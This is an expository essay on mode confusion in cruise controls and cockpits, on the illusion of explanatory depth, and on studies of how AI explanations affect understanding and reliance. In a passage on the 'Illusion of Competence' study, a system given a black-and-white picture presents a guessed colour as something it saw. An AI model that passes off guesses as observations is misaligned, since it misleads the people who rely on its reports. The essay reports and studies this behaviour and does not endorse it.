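The check detects three faults in pairs of machine and user-model states. A pair is an error state if the user's model places the machine in a different mode from the one it is in. It is a blocking state if the machine can make a mode change that is missing from the user's model. It is an augmenting state if the user's model includes a mode change that the machine will not make.

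The pilots' difficulties illustrate all these faults. A pilot who does not know that the vertical speed mode can switch off by itself is in a blocking state. Once it switches off without her noticing, she is in an error state. The six pilots who expected the approach button to cancel the approach mode had a model with an augmenting state.

An aircraft has too many combinations of modes to compare by hand, but software can search them. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes how a team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins used related methods on a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system. The team found hidden modes, commands that the system ignored, and unexpected ways of entering and leaving modes.

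### The check applied to a cruise control

Andre and Degani describe an incident in which Degani, driving on a motorway on a rainy night, set his cruise control to about 40 miles per hour to match the traffic. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for some ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control. He lifted his foot, expecting the car to slow down on the ramp, but just below 40 the cruise control took over again. The car sped into an intersection that was luckily empty, and he lost control of the car.

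Andre and Degani divide the system into five states. The names here are simpler than theirs, and the last column assumes a stored speed of 40 wherever the system has one.

| State | Who controls the speed | Switch | With the driver's foot off the pedals at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver | Off | The car keeps slowing |
| Ready: on, with no speed stored | Driver | On | The car keeps slowing |
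| Stored: the driver has braked, but the system still holds the set speed | Driver | On | The car keeps slowing |
| Overridden: the driver is using the gas pedal to go faster than the set speed | Driver | On | The cruise control takes over |
| Active | Cruise control | On | The car holds its speed |

Sliding the switch on takes the cruise control from Off to Ready, and pressing "set" makes it Active. Pressing the gas pedal then changes it to Overridden, and braking changes it from Active or Overridden to Stored. Pressing "resume" changes it from Stored back to Active. Sliding the switch off always returns it to Off. The driver causes all of these transitions directly, and the only automatic one is from Overridden back to Active, which happens when the car slows to the set speed.

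The car in the incident had no light showing that the cruise control was engaged. A driver can distinguish three situations from the position of the switch and her own foot on the pedal: "off", "I control the speed" and "the car controls the speed". Suppose her model also contains the rule that she stays in control until she presses a button. Running the machine and this model together through that night's events gives the following pairs.

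| Event | Machine | Driver's model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| She slides the switch on | Ready | I control the speed | They agree |
| She presses "set" at 40 | Active | The car controls the speed | They agree |
| She presses the gas pedal and reaches 60 | Overridden | I control the speed | Blocking state: her model lacks the change that will happen at 40 |
| She lifts her foot and the car slows to 40 | Active | I control the speed | Error state |

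If she changes her rule and expects the car to take over at the set speed, her prediction will be right when the system is Overridden but wrong when it is Stored. If she braked earlier and has been using the gas pedal since, she will lift her foot and wait for the car to hold 40, but it will keep slowing. The new rule replaces a blocking state with an augmenting one. Neither rule can work in both cases, because the car behaves differently even though the switch and her foot are in the same positions.

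Andre and Degani make the same point by comparing Ready with Overridden. Even a driver with a complete and accurate model of the system, they note, could not tell which of the two it was in. Their analysis makes the strong assumption that she does not remember what she did earlier. A driver who remembers pressing "set" and has not braked since can predict the takeover. But a driver can forget over ten miles, as Degani did, and a designer who relies on memory should at least decide how long the user has to remember.

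Andre and Degani call for clear feedback about the mode but do not specify a design. The table of states suggests that a single light would be enough if it were on in the Overridden and Active states and off in the others. A driver with her foot on the gas pedal would then know that, when she lifts it, the cruise control will take over at the set speed if the light is on, and the car will keep slowing if it is off. The light must show whether the cruise control is engaged, because a light wired to the on/off switch would be on in every state except Off and would add nothing to what the switch already shows.

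The cruise control light would not show the speed at which the car will take over. It also would not distinguish Ready from Stored, which matters if the driver presses "resume", because the car may speed up in Stored but do nothing in Ready. Displaying the set speed would solve both problems if the number were bright while the cruise control was engaged, dim while the speed was only stored, and absent otherwise.

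### Mode changes that pilots do not notice

A display that passes the check carries enough information for a user who reads it correctly and knows the rules, but the user may still not look at it. In the incident, the new light would have been on for ten miles by the time Degani reached the exit, and a tired driver in the dark might well have stopped noticing it.

Airliners already highlight mode changes, with limited success. On Boeing's main flight display, a green box appears briefly around the label of a new mode, but Rosenkrans quotes a finding that pilots still miss 30–40% of these changes. The figure comes from a paper that Boeing researchers Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw presented at a conference in Toulouse in September 2004. The paper attributes the figure to "Boeing research". Rosenkrans does not say how many pilots took part or how the researchers decided that a pilot had missed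 a change, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate for the displays of that time.

A missed label does no harm if the pilot already knows the mode or if the change has little effect on the flight. But Rosenkrans also cites a simulator experiment, reported in 1995, in which researchers triggered changes in the modes controlling climb and descent. Of the 12 pilots, 11 strayed significantly from their intended path, even though the display showed each change normally.

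Pilots also miss mode changes on real flights. In December 2007, the captain of a Boeing 737-700 reported that turbulence from another aircraft had knocked the system out of the mode that was turning the aircraft to an assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed the new mode, and the aircraft flew about 70 degrees past the heading before air traffic control corrected them.

More conspicuous labels should help, and US Federal Aviation Administration guidance suggests flashing a newly engaged mode or putting a box around it for about 10 seconds. But Sarter and Woods point out that pilots do not watch the mode labels continuously, and for much of a flight do not need to. They look when they expect a change, so a pilot who does not know that a mode can switch by itself is less likely to be looking when it does.

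## Why a device with visible parts feels understood

Pilots with about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits still discovered in Sarter and Woods's simulator that they did not know some of their aircraft's rules. People also overrate their understanding of zippers and toilets, which are far simpler than an airliner and have no modes. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 and named it the illusion of explanatory depth.

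### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, including a can opener and a zipper. For four of the items, they went on to:

1. write a detailed explanation of how the item works, step by step, and rate their understanding again;
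2. answer a diagnostic question that requires knowing the mechanism, and rate again;
3. read a short expert explanation, and rate how much they had understood before reading it;
4. rate how well they understood the item now.

A zipper shows why writing an explanation is hard. Most people can say that pulling the tab joins the two rows of teeth, but a full explanation must include how they join. The slider brings the rows together at an angle, so that a bump on each tooth enters a hollow in the tooth opposite. Once the teeth lie flat, they cannot slide apart. Someone who has used zippers all her life may write "the slider pushes the teeth together" and find that she has nothing to add.

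Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) cites an estimate of 0.49 standard deviations for the drop in two of Rozenblit and Keil's experiments. If the standard deviation was around 1.8 points, as in later experiments with similar scales, the drop was a little under one point on a seven-point scale.

Rozenblit and Keil also tried the procedure with other kinds of knowledge. The drop was much smaller for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for stories, such as the plots of films. They found no drop for procedures, such as how to cook pasta. General overconfidence is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it should make people overrate their knowledge of procedures too. People may judge these other kinds of knowledge more accurately because they get more practice at checking them. Someone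 who tries to name the capital of Peru finds out at once whether a name comes to mind, and someone who cooks pasta every week has gone through all the steps, but few people ever have to explain how a zipper works.

The drop is a change in felt understanding, which can differ from the gap between felt and tested understanding. A psychologist at the University of Liverpool tested knowledge of bicycles more directly by asking 81 people, most of whom seldom or never cycled, to add the pedals, chain and missing part of the frame to a sketch. Of these, 44% made at least one mistake that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. A common mistake was to run the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Yet participants' average rating of their own understanding was 4.6 out of 7 before the test and 4.5 after it. Nobody had told them which drawings were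 wrong, so someone who had drawn a complete but impossible bicycle had little reason to lower their rating.

This fits Wilson and Marsh's finding, in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, that the drop is related to how complete people judge their own explanation to be. Explaining seems to help people notice missing steps more than wrong ones.

### Taking visible parts for the mechanism

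Rozenblit and Keil found that participants' first ratings of their own understanding were higher for devices with more visible parts relative to hidden ones. They suggested that people mistake seeing a mechanism for understanding it. A bicycle's pedals, chain and wheels are all visible, so a rider can work out much of what they do by looking. She may then believe she knows how a bicycle works, even if she can explain it only with one in front of her.

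The bicycle test supports part of this account. When another 58 people from the same population could look at a real bicycle as they drew, only 16% made a mistake. People can therefore get much of what they need to know about a bicycle by looking at it, and many of them have not memorized it.

The correlation is weaker evidence. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) points out that devices with a high ratio of visible to hidden parts also tend to have fewer parts overall. A television hides most of its parts, but it also has far more of them than a can opener. People may give the television a lower rating simply because it is harder to understand.

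Zemla and Corral avoided this difficulty by comparing ratings of the same devices. They asked 329 students to rate how well they understood 41 devices, including a car, a stapler and a desk fan. Half the students saw pictures of the whole devices, and the other half saw pictures that showed the parts, such as a car with the hood up or a stapler in six pieces. Students who saw the parts gave an average rating of 4.22, compared with 5.37 for those who saw whole devices, which is the opposite of what we would expect if seeing parts makes a device feel understood. Ratings were higher for the whole-device pictures for 40 of the 41 devices, and the spray bottle's ratings were nearly equal in the two groups.

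The stapler experiment shows that exposing the inside of a device can lower felt understanding. It does not refute Rozenblit and Keil, because the parts in a photograph of a dismantled stapler are not moving and may be unfamiliar, while a rider watches a bicycle's parts every day. Parts may have to be familiar, or visibly working, before people take them for an explanation, but neither experiment tested that.

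### Taking skilled use for understanding

Anyone can flush a toilet by pressing a handle. In many toilets, the rush of water then fills a bent pipe behind the bowl and starts a siphon that empties the bowl. A person asked how well she understands a toilet may judge by how well she can use the handle, which she has done for decades, and think of the siphon only when she has to write an explanation. In English, "How does this work?" can mean either how to use a device or what happens inside it. Zemla and Corral note that someone who asks it about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works.

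If this confusion causes the illusion, a more specific question should reduce it. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, tested this with 83 students, who explained a zipper and a manual air pump. Some students first rated their general understanding, as in the original experiments, while others rated how deeply they understood the devices' physical and mechanical workings. The specific question reduced the drop in ratings by about 0.6 standard deviations. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz report that the illusion disappeared for the air pump and shrank for the zipper. Their combined analysis seems to treat ratings of the two devices as independent even when they came from the same student, which overstates its precision. But the reduction was also statistically significant for each device separately.

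Silk-Eglit and Kurtz conclude that much of the illusion comes from people answering one question before they explain and a different one afterwards. If so, a person who gives herself a 6 for using an air pump and a 3 for explaining it may be right both times. However, participants in the standard procedure have already seen examples of deep understanding of a mechanism. Zemla and Corral therefore regard any remaining confusion as a real error of self-assessment, because people still consider the wrong kind of understanding after learning which kind the scale refers to. The ambiguity is greater in everyday life, where nobody supplies examples.

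Zemla and Corral's pictures of dismantled devices can also be read as a test of this cause, since they direct attention to the mechanism. But the pictures may also have lowered ratings by showing students parts they did not recognise. Giving a lower rating for that reason would be a sensible response to new evidence and would not involve confusing use with mechanism.

In a second experiment, with 381 students and no pictures, Zemla and Corral paired each rating with a true-or-false statement about something else. One group read statements about mechanisms, such as the false claim that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Another group read statements about functions, such as the claim that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time, and a control group read no statements.

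| Group | Average rating of the same 41 devices |
|---|---|
| Statements about mechanisms | 4.84 |
| Statements about functions | 5.10 |
| No statements | 5.11 |

The students in the last two groups gave almost identical ratings, as one would expect if people think about function unless something directs them to mechanism. Zemla and Corral caution against reading much into the lack of a difference. The effect of the mechanism statements was also small, about a quarter of a point, compared with more than a point for the pictures. The two manipulations may differ in strength, but unfamiliar parts may also have caused much of the effect in the picture experiment.

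The quarter-point drop has another possible explanation. Statements about mechanisms were harder, and students who had just struggled with one might have felt less competent in general. Zemla and Corral offer some evidence against this, since the devices whose ratings fell most in one experiment tended to be the same in the other. However, the correlation was only 0.32, and the ratings came from different groups of students. Zemla and Corral suggest giving people difficult mathematics problems instead, to see whether ratings of staplers and fans fall just as much.

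Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion for earthquakes and tides, which nobody operates and which have no designed function, so confusing use with mechanism cannot be the whole cause. The illusion appeared somewhat larger for devices, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they judged the confusion to be a small factor.

### Taking available information for knowledge

People also rate their own understanding higher when the answer is available elsewhere. Zemla and Corral cite experiments in which participants felt they understood things better when they had access to information, for instance on the internet. In another, people thought they understood a phenomenon better after hearing that scientists understood it, although they learned nothing about how it worked.

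The bicycle is also an example of relying on outside information. Someone who can glance at the chain, search the internet or ask a chatbot can answer many questions, and for most purposes that is enough. Treating this access as understanding becomes an error when she expects to manage without the source or needs to judge whether it is right. For example, if everything she knows about zippers comes from a chatbot, having the chatbot does not help her recognise a false explanation of one.

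Some images and videos can make people more confident while adding little or nothing to what they could learn, which matters for the design of displays. Zemla and Corral describe an experiment in which people watched a video of a pilot landing a plane. The viewers became more confident that they could land one safely, though a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". In another experiment, people rated their understanding of findings about the brain more highly when they saw images of brain activity than when they saw a bar graph with the same information.

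Gaviria and Corredor studied a related social influence, the sense that one ought to know something. They had earlier found larger illusions for topics that people considered socially desirable to understand. In their 2024 experiment, 255 students rated and explained events in their country's history, some while also memorising patterns and syllables under time pressure. Neither the desirability of the topic nor the extra mental work directly affected the illusion, so the earlier result did not replicate. Students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion, and those who reasoned more analytically showed a smaller one. The memory finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirming in a new experiment.

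### Explaining one thing lowers the rating of another

In 2023, Ethan Meyers and colleagues reported that explaining one phenomenon also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood an unrelated one. The usual interpretation, that a person who tries to explain a zipper discovers what she does not know about zippers, does not predict this result.

A thesis from the University of Waterloo, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, followed this up in six preregistered experiments. After trying to explain how helicopters or zippers work, for example, participants gave lower ratings of how well they understood speedometers, though they had learned nothing new about them. The thesis proposes that failing to explain something shows people the gaps in their knowledge of it and also temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

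Suppose, as an invented example, that ratings fall by 1.0 point for the device people explain and by 0.6 for devices they do not. Only the 0.4 difference is specific to the explained device. The other 0.6 would have appeared anyway, but a researcher who measured only the explained device would attribute the full 1.0-point drop to newly discovered gaps in understanding.

A general drop could still be reasonable. Someone who finds that she has badly overrated her knowledge of zippers may suspect that her 6 for speedometers was too high as well. But she could also overcorrect and lower her rating for a device she understands well. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to test what she knows about speedometers.

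The thesis compared participants' ratings with the quality of their explanations, which ChatGPT scored. Participants whose first rating most exceeded the quality of their explanation lowered their rating most, but only for items they had explained, which supports an effect specific to the item. However, the excess and the drop are both calculated from the first rating, so a first rating that happened to be too high could produce some of the correlation.

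Other results in the thesis complicate the original contrast between kinds of knowledge. Participants did show the illusion for the plots of familiar films, but as in 2002, they did not show it for common procedures. When common procedures were added to a design that had twice produced the illusion, it disappeared. If these results hold up, the size of the drop depends a good deal on which other items are on the list, even though those items do not change what a person knows about a zipper.

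How far people's ratings of their understanding fall also depends on what they do between the two ratings. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked some students to compare each device with similar ones after the first rating and before explaining it, hoping to get better explanations. The explanations stayed shallow, and their ratings fell further than those of students who had only described what the device looked like. Because the comparison came after the first rating, it could not have inflated that rating. It must have made the students feel less knowledgeable afterwards, so the larger drop is not evidence that they started out more overconfident.

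*Most of us are overconfident about how much we understand things* (Jarrett, 2016) describes research in which people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after only reflecting on whether they could explain something step by step, so they may not need to write an explanation. This makes sense if part of the effect comes from realising what the question requires.

### Regression to the mean

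A more mundane possibility is that some of the drop would occur without any explaining. Ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next for no particular reason. If a researcher selects the devices that someone rated highest, some of them will be there because their first ratings happened to be too high, and the second ratings will on average be lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When both sets of ratings have the same average m and the same spread, and r is the correlation between them, the expected second rating is:

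m + r × (first rating − m)

If ratings average 4 and the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.7, devices first rated 6 would average 5.4 the second time, a drop of 0.6 unrelated to insight. Devices whose first ratings average 4 would show no such drop. The objection is therefore serious for a study that selects devices with high first ratings or looks only at the most confident participants, but much weaker when the researcher chooses the test devices beforehand, as Silk-Eglit and Kurtz did.

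Regression to the mean also doesn't explain why ratings for procedures don't drop, unless people rate procedures far more consistently than devices. Nor can it explain the differences in Zemla and Corral's experiments, because each student rated each device only once. A control group that rated its understanding twice without explaining anything would show how much of the drop comes from repetition alone.

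These objections weaken the case for the illusion but don't refute it. People do tend to rate their understanding of devices higher before they have to think about the mechanisms than they do afterward, and the bicycle drawings show that basic knowledge is often missing. But the drop in ratings is a poor measure of how much someone has overrated her knowledge of a particular device. A general loss of confidence can add to the drop, and someone whose explanation is complete but wrong can lower her rating too little.

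### From zippers to software

Software has no parts that a user can watch, so the explanation based on visible parts does not apply to it directly. If Rozenblit and Keil's correlation reflects a real effect of visibility, people should feel that they understand an app less well than a bicycle. But an interface can show things that look like parts, such as a diagram with arrows or an animation of a gear turning. The experiments with the pilot video and the brain images suggest that such pictures could make users feel that they understand the software better, even if the pictures have little to do with the computation. Neither experiment involved software, so this is a guess that needs testing.

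The confusion between knowing how to use a device and knowing how it works carries over more easily to apps. Someone who opens the heating app every day can set a schedule without thinking, and she may therefore rate her understanding of the system highly. If she doubts her understanding of a zipper, she can look at it. Being able to look helps, since 58 people with a bicycle in front of them did much better than those without one. The app gives her no parts to inspect, only the same "On" as before, which neither shows the mechanism nor reminds her that there is one.

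Writing an explanation may not show people that they misunderstand a device if their explanation is coherent but wrong. Many people turn a thermostat all the way up to heat a cold room faster, as if it were a tap. An ordinary thermostat only switches the heating on until the room reaches the chosen temperature, so a higher setting does not heat the room faster. The tap theory has no missing step that would alert people to the mistake, and it seems to work because the room does get warm.

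Correct predictions can hide the same problem. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes how Isaac Newton, asked in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was most probable, calculated the right answer but gave a faulty explanation for it. His explanation would have produced wrong answers to slightly different dice problems. Similarly, a user who correctly predicts what an app will do on ordinary days may be relying on an explanation that fails when conditions change, and she would still score well on a test that covered only ordinary days.

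Rozenblit and Keil could give participants an expert's explanation of a zipper to compare with their own, but no such explanation may exist for software that learned its decision logic from data. Shiffrin and colleagues observe that systems such as ChatGPT often predict well but are so complex that almost nobody understands them. They also describe an illusion of explanatory completeness, in which people who admit that they do not fully understand something still assume that the best experts do. That assumption may be false for learned systems, and a user who wants to check her understanding of one may have only the explanations that its interface provides.

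## Explanations of algorithmic decisions and the understanding they give

A loan officer whose software rates an applicant as risky may see a short explanation beside the rating, such as a list of the facts that raised or lowered it. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop such explanations for models too complex to follow directly. Many are local, meaning they explain one prediction instead of the whole model. People still use them to work out what the model does in general, and with one widely used type they can easily get this wrong.

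### One prediction split into contributions

An additive local explanation splits a prediction into a starting value and a contribution from each input:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the model's output for the case x, φ₀ is the starting value, often the average output, and φᵢ is the contribution of input i. For example, if the average risk is 30% and an applicant's is 50%, the explanation might attribute +25 percentage points to a missed payment and −5 to a steady job.

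Many other splits would also add up to 50%. SHAP, a popular software package, calculates one using Shapley values, which come from game theory. In principle, the calculation switches the inputs from their starting values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order. An input's contribution is the average change in the output when that input is switched.

Take a model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁·x₂, where both inputs start at 0 and the case to explain is (1, 1).

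- If x₁ changes first, the output stays at 0, then rises to 1 when x₂ changes. In this order x₁ contributes 0 and x₂ contributes 1.
- If x₂ changes first, x₂ contributes 0 and x₁ contributes 1.

Each input's contribution averages one half, so the explanation is 1 = 0 + ½ + ½. But x₁ alone gives f(1, 0) = 0, not the one half a reader will naturally expect. A loan model, for example, might raise the risk only when an applicant has both a missed payment (x₁) and no steady job (x₂).

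Two other rules have exactly the same explanation at (1, 1).

| Rule | Contributions at (1, 1) | Output with x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs are necessary: x₁·x₂ | ½ and ½ | 0 |
| Each input counts for half: (x₁ + x₂)/2 | ½ and ½ | ½ |
| Either input is enough: the larger of x₁ and x₂ | ½ and ½ | 1 |

Like the heating app's single screen for three boiler states, this explanation fits three kinds of decision logic, and the reader's guess is right for only one of them. The explanation accurately divides this output among the inputs but leaves out how they interact.

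Comparing cases can reveal the interaction. Under the multiplication rule, x₁ contributes one half at (1, 1) and nothing at (1, 0), so its effect must depend on x₂. With seven inputs, though, there are 21 pairs, as well as larger combinations. An interface can also draw the interactions, but this is hard to do clearly. In the user study for *FINCH* (2025), a tool that displays them, the participants all had a lot of experience with machine learning and still struggled with that part of the display, though three eventually felt that they understood it.

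### Ratings before and after a test

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people without technical training overrate what they learn from SHAP explanations. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. A model combining the votes of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts, including credit history and number of dependents. A table showed 16 loan requests, with facts shaded red if they raised the predicted risk and blue if they lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependents took 7 percentage points off the starting value of 32%. Participants could load more requests or invent their own to see what the model would predict.

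Forty people from a university mailing list took part under supervision by video call, and 107 crowd workers took part online alone. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. A rating of 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the inputs, and 7 meant also knowing the effects of particular values and their interactions. The procedure followed Rozenblit and Keil's experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth.

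| Stage | Supervised group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

For most of the test questions, participants had to predict the model's output for a new borrower. The supervised group got an average of 2.85 of these eight questions right and the online group 2.66, while guessing would have given 1.86. On a scale from 0 to 1, the online group's rating of their own understanding after exploring the explanations was 0.63, and their test score was 0.33. These figures may not be directly comparable, especially because an answer counted as right only if it fell in the correct 20-point range of risk. But participants evidently expected to do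 better, because 67% of the online group lowered their rating when they saw their results.

Writing an explanation clearly lowered ratings in the supervised group but barely lowered them online. The supervised participants had spent 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 3.8 minutes for the online participants. Chromik and colleagues suggest that self-explanation corrects people's ratings only if they put in the effort. The groups also came from different populations, so supervision may not fully explain the difference.

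The study provides less clear evidence of how much of the overconfidence came from the explanations. The online group already rated its understanding at 4.33 after seeing just the predictions, and the explanations raised that rating by only 0.42. Participants also did not take the test before seeing the explanations, so they may have started out overconfident and then learned about as much as they thought they had.

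Six supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments showed the kind of mistake expected from the multiplication example. One decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of the other inputs, then loaded more requests and found an exception. All six realised that the inputs interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some remembered a rule based on one or two facts, such as being self-employed in a rural area, and missed that another fact, such as gender, also mattered.

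In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested whether people read more into explanations than they contain. They showed 200 people explanations of simple models, each with one statement that followed from the explanation and one that the explanation did not settle. People understood lists of important inputs more easily than counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. But they also read more into the lists than was there, and those who did so were more confident than those who recognised the limits. The explanations were accurate, so the mistakes did not come from errors in them.

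### Explanations without information

In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason, 94% if they were told the researcher was in a rush, and 93% if they were given the empty reason "because I have to make copies."

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) ran a similar study with a mock-up of a diet app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but it recommended a salad for lunch. One version gave no explanations, another gave empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and a third described how the app supposedly used the mother's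 age, weight and height to calculate calories and nutrients.

| Version | Agreed that they understood how the algorithm processed the data | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Empty explanation | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Informative explanation | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

These differences are only suggestive because each group had ten people, all with a background in IT. The empty explanations also had some content. One included the claim that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm", which is a reason to choose the salad for anyone who believes it. This could explain the lunch choices, but it is harder to see why it would make users feel that they understood the processing, because it doesn't describe how the algorithm works.

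Other experiments found that poor explanations can reduce people's trust in a system. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with advice from an AI. Fewer people followed the AI's advice when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. These results may differ from those for the diet app because people can compare an explanation about a song or a picture with their own impression, whereas the app's users had nothing to compare its explanations with.

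### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Whether users feel they understand a system matters less if they still catch its mistakes. In several early studies that seemed to show explanations improving people's decisions, the AI systems were much more accurate than the participants. An explanation that merely persuaded participants to agree with the AI would therefore have raised their scores, and always agreeing with it would have raised them further.

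In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). All the AI-assisted groups saw the system's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that most influenced the prediction, chosen by LIME, another local method. For the LSAT, it was a short argument written by a person.

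On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when highlighting explained its answer. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The pattern was the same on the LSAT questions, even though the explanations there were clear and well written.

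Book reviews were an exception. When the AI got a review wrong, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, and participants learned the right answer after every review. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants relied on the AI less after seeing it make a few obvious mistakes.

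### Colours that the system never received

Explanations could still be useful if they revealed what a system cannot do. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Illusion of Competence* by giving systems that answer questions about pictures either the original picture or a black-and-white copy. They chose questions that the systems answered correctly with the colour picture and wrongly with the copy. The 160 participants always saw the colour picture and did not know about the copies. Half saw only the systems' answers, and half also saw a written explanation.

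For one black-and-white landscape, a system answered that the season was fall because the trees were green and the grass was dry. It had guessed the colour from the rest of the scene but presented it as an observation, much as the display on the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge presented estimated positions as if they were measured.

Participants rated the systems' abilities from 1 to 5. For the black-and-white items, the average rating for recognising colours was 1.7 to 1.8 without explanations and 1.9 to 2.4 with them, depending on the system and set of pictures. Ratings for shapes, materials, understanding the scene and overall competence were also higher with explanations.

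These ratings are low, so the explanations did not convince people that the systems worked well. They made a missing ability look somewhat less bad, the opposite of what Sieker and colleagues had expected. Each participant saw some systems with colour and some without, and rated each item separately. Someone who used one colour-blind system for a week might notice the pattern, with or without explanations.

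### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Explanations written by chatbots have much the same effect on agreement. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Adding explanations with supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers by less, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. Both sources and explanations made participants more confident in their own answers, so their confidence was not a guide to which of the two helped them catch mistakes.

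An obvious response is to make explanations describe the model more accurately. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much this would help. They told 200 people that an AI was sorting wavy curves into two classes. In fact, the class depended only on whether a certain stretch of the curve contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B). Similar bumps elsewhere made that stretch hard to find, so the curves were highlighted to show where to look. The highlighting was in exactly the right place for some participants and partly off target for others. Everyone practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

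| Share of the highlighting on the right stretch | Average correct predictions (chance is 50%) | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

Inaccurate highlighting clearly did harm, but even in the 100% group, where the highlighting was accurate, some people predicted very well while others stayed near chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern, so people can predict correctly but explain incorrectly, as in Newton's answer about dice.

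Baer and colleagues also found that participants' ratings of the explanations, including how well they understood, were related to their test scores only when the highlighting was fully correct. Users of real systems seldom know how accurate the explanations are, so they usually cannot tell whether their feeling of understanding is a useful guide.

This makes it hard to judge newer interfaces that add written text to SHAP charts. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople rated the charts as easier to understand when they came with text written by a language model, especially text adapted to their background. Ratings alone cannot distinguish better understanding from an illusion of it, and *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) raises the possibility that similar text increases trust through either one.

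A low rating for understanding doesn't necessarily mean an explanation is bad. In a loan experiment described in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than explanations based on the importance of each input. Xuan and colleagues had found counterfactuals harder to understand but also less likely to mislead.

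### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that the earlier experiments gave people little reason to use the explanations. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of doing so. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer.

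A simplified calculation shows when an explanation should matter. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong and B the value of a right answer, and assume that anyone who checks ends up with the right answer. Checking is then worth p × B, and an explanation changes what a person does when:

cost of checking with the explanation < p × B < cost of solving the problem alone

If a problem is easy, users can find the AI's mistakes without an explanation, and if an explanation is hard to follow, they won't use it. Whether they check the AI's answers also depends on the reward. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking an answer is worth 10 cents of effort. If a right answer earns one cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone would bother.

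Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning with 731 people and mazes with four possible exits. In most of the experiments, a simulated AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and this path passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The five experiments varied how much effort it took to check the suggestion and how much people gained by checking.

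1. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. On large mazes, where finding the way alone was hard, it reduced overreliance. The researchers had expected a reduction on medium mazes too.
2. A written path ("left, up, right...") led to more overreliance than a highlighted one. It was no better than having no explanation.
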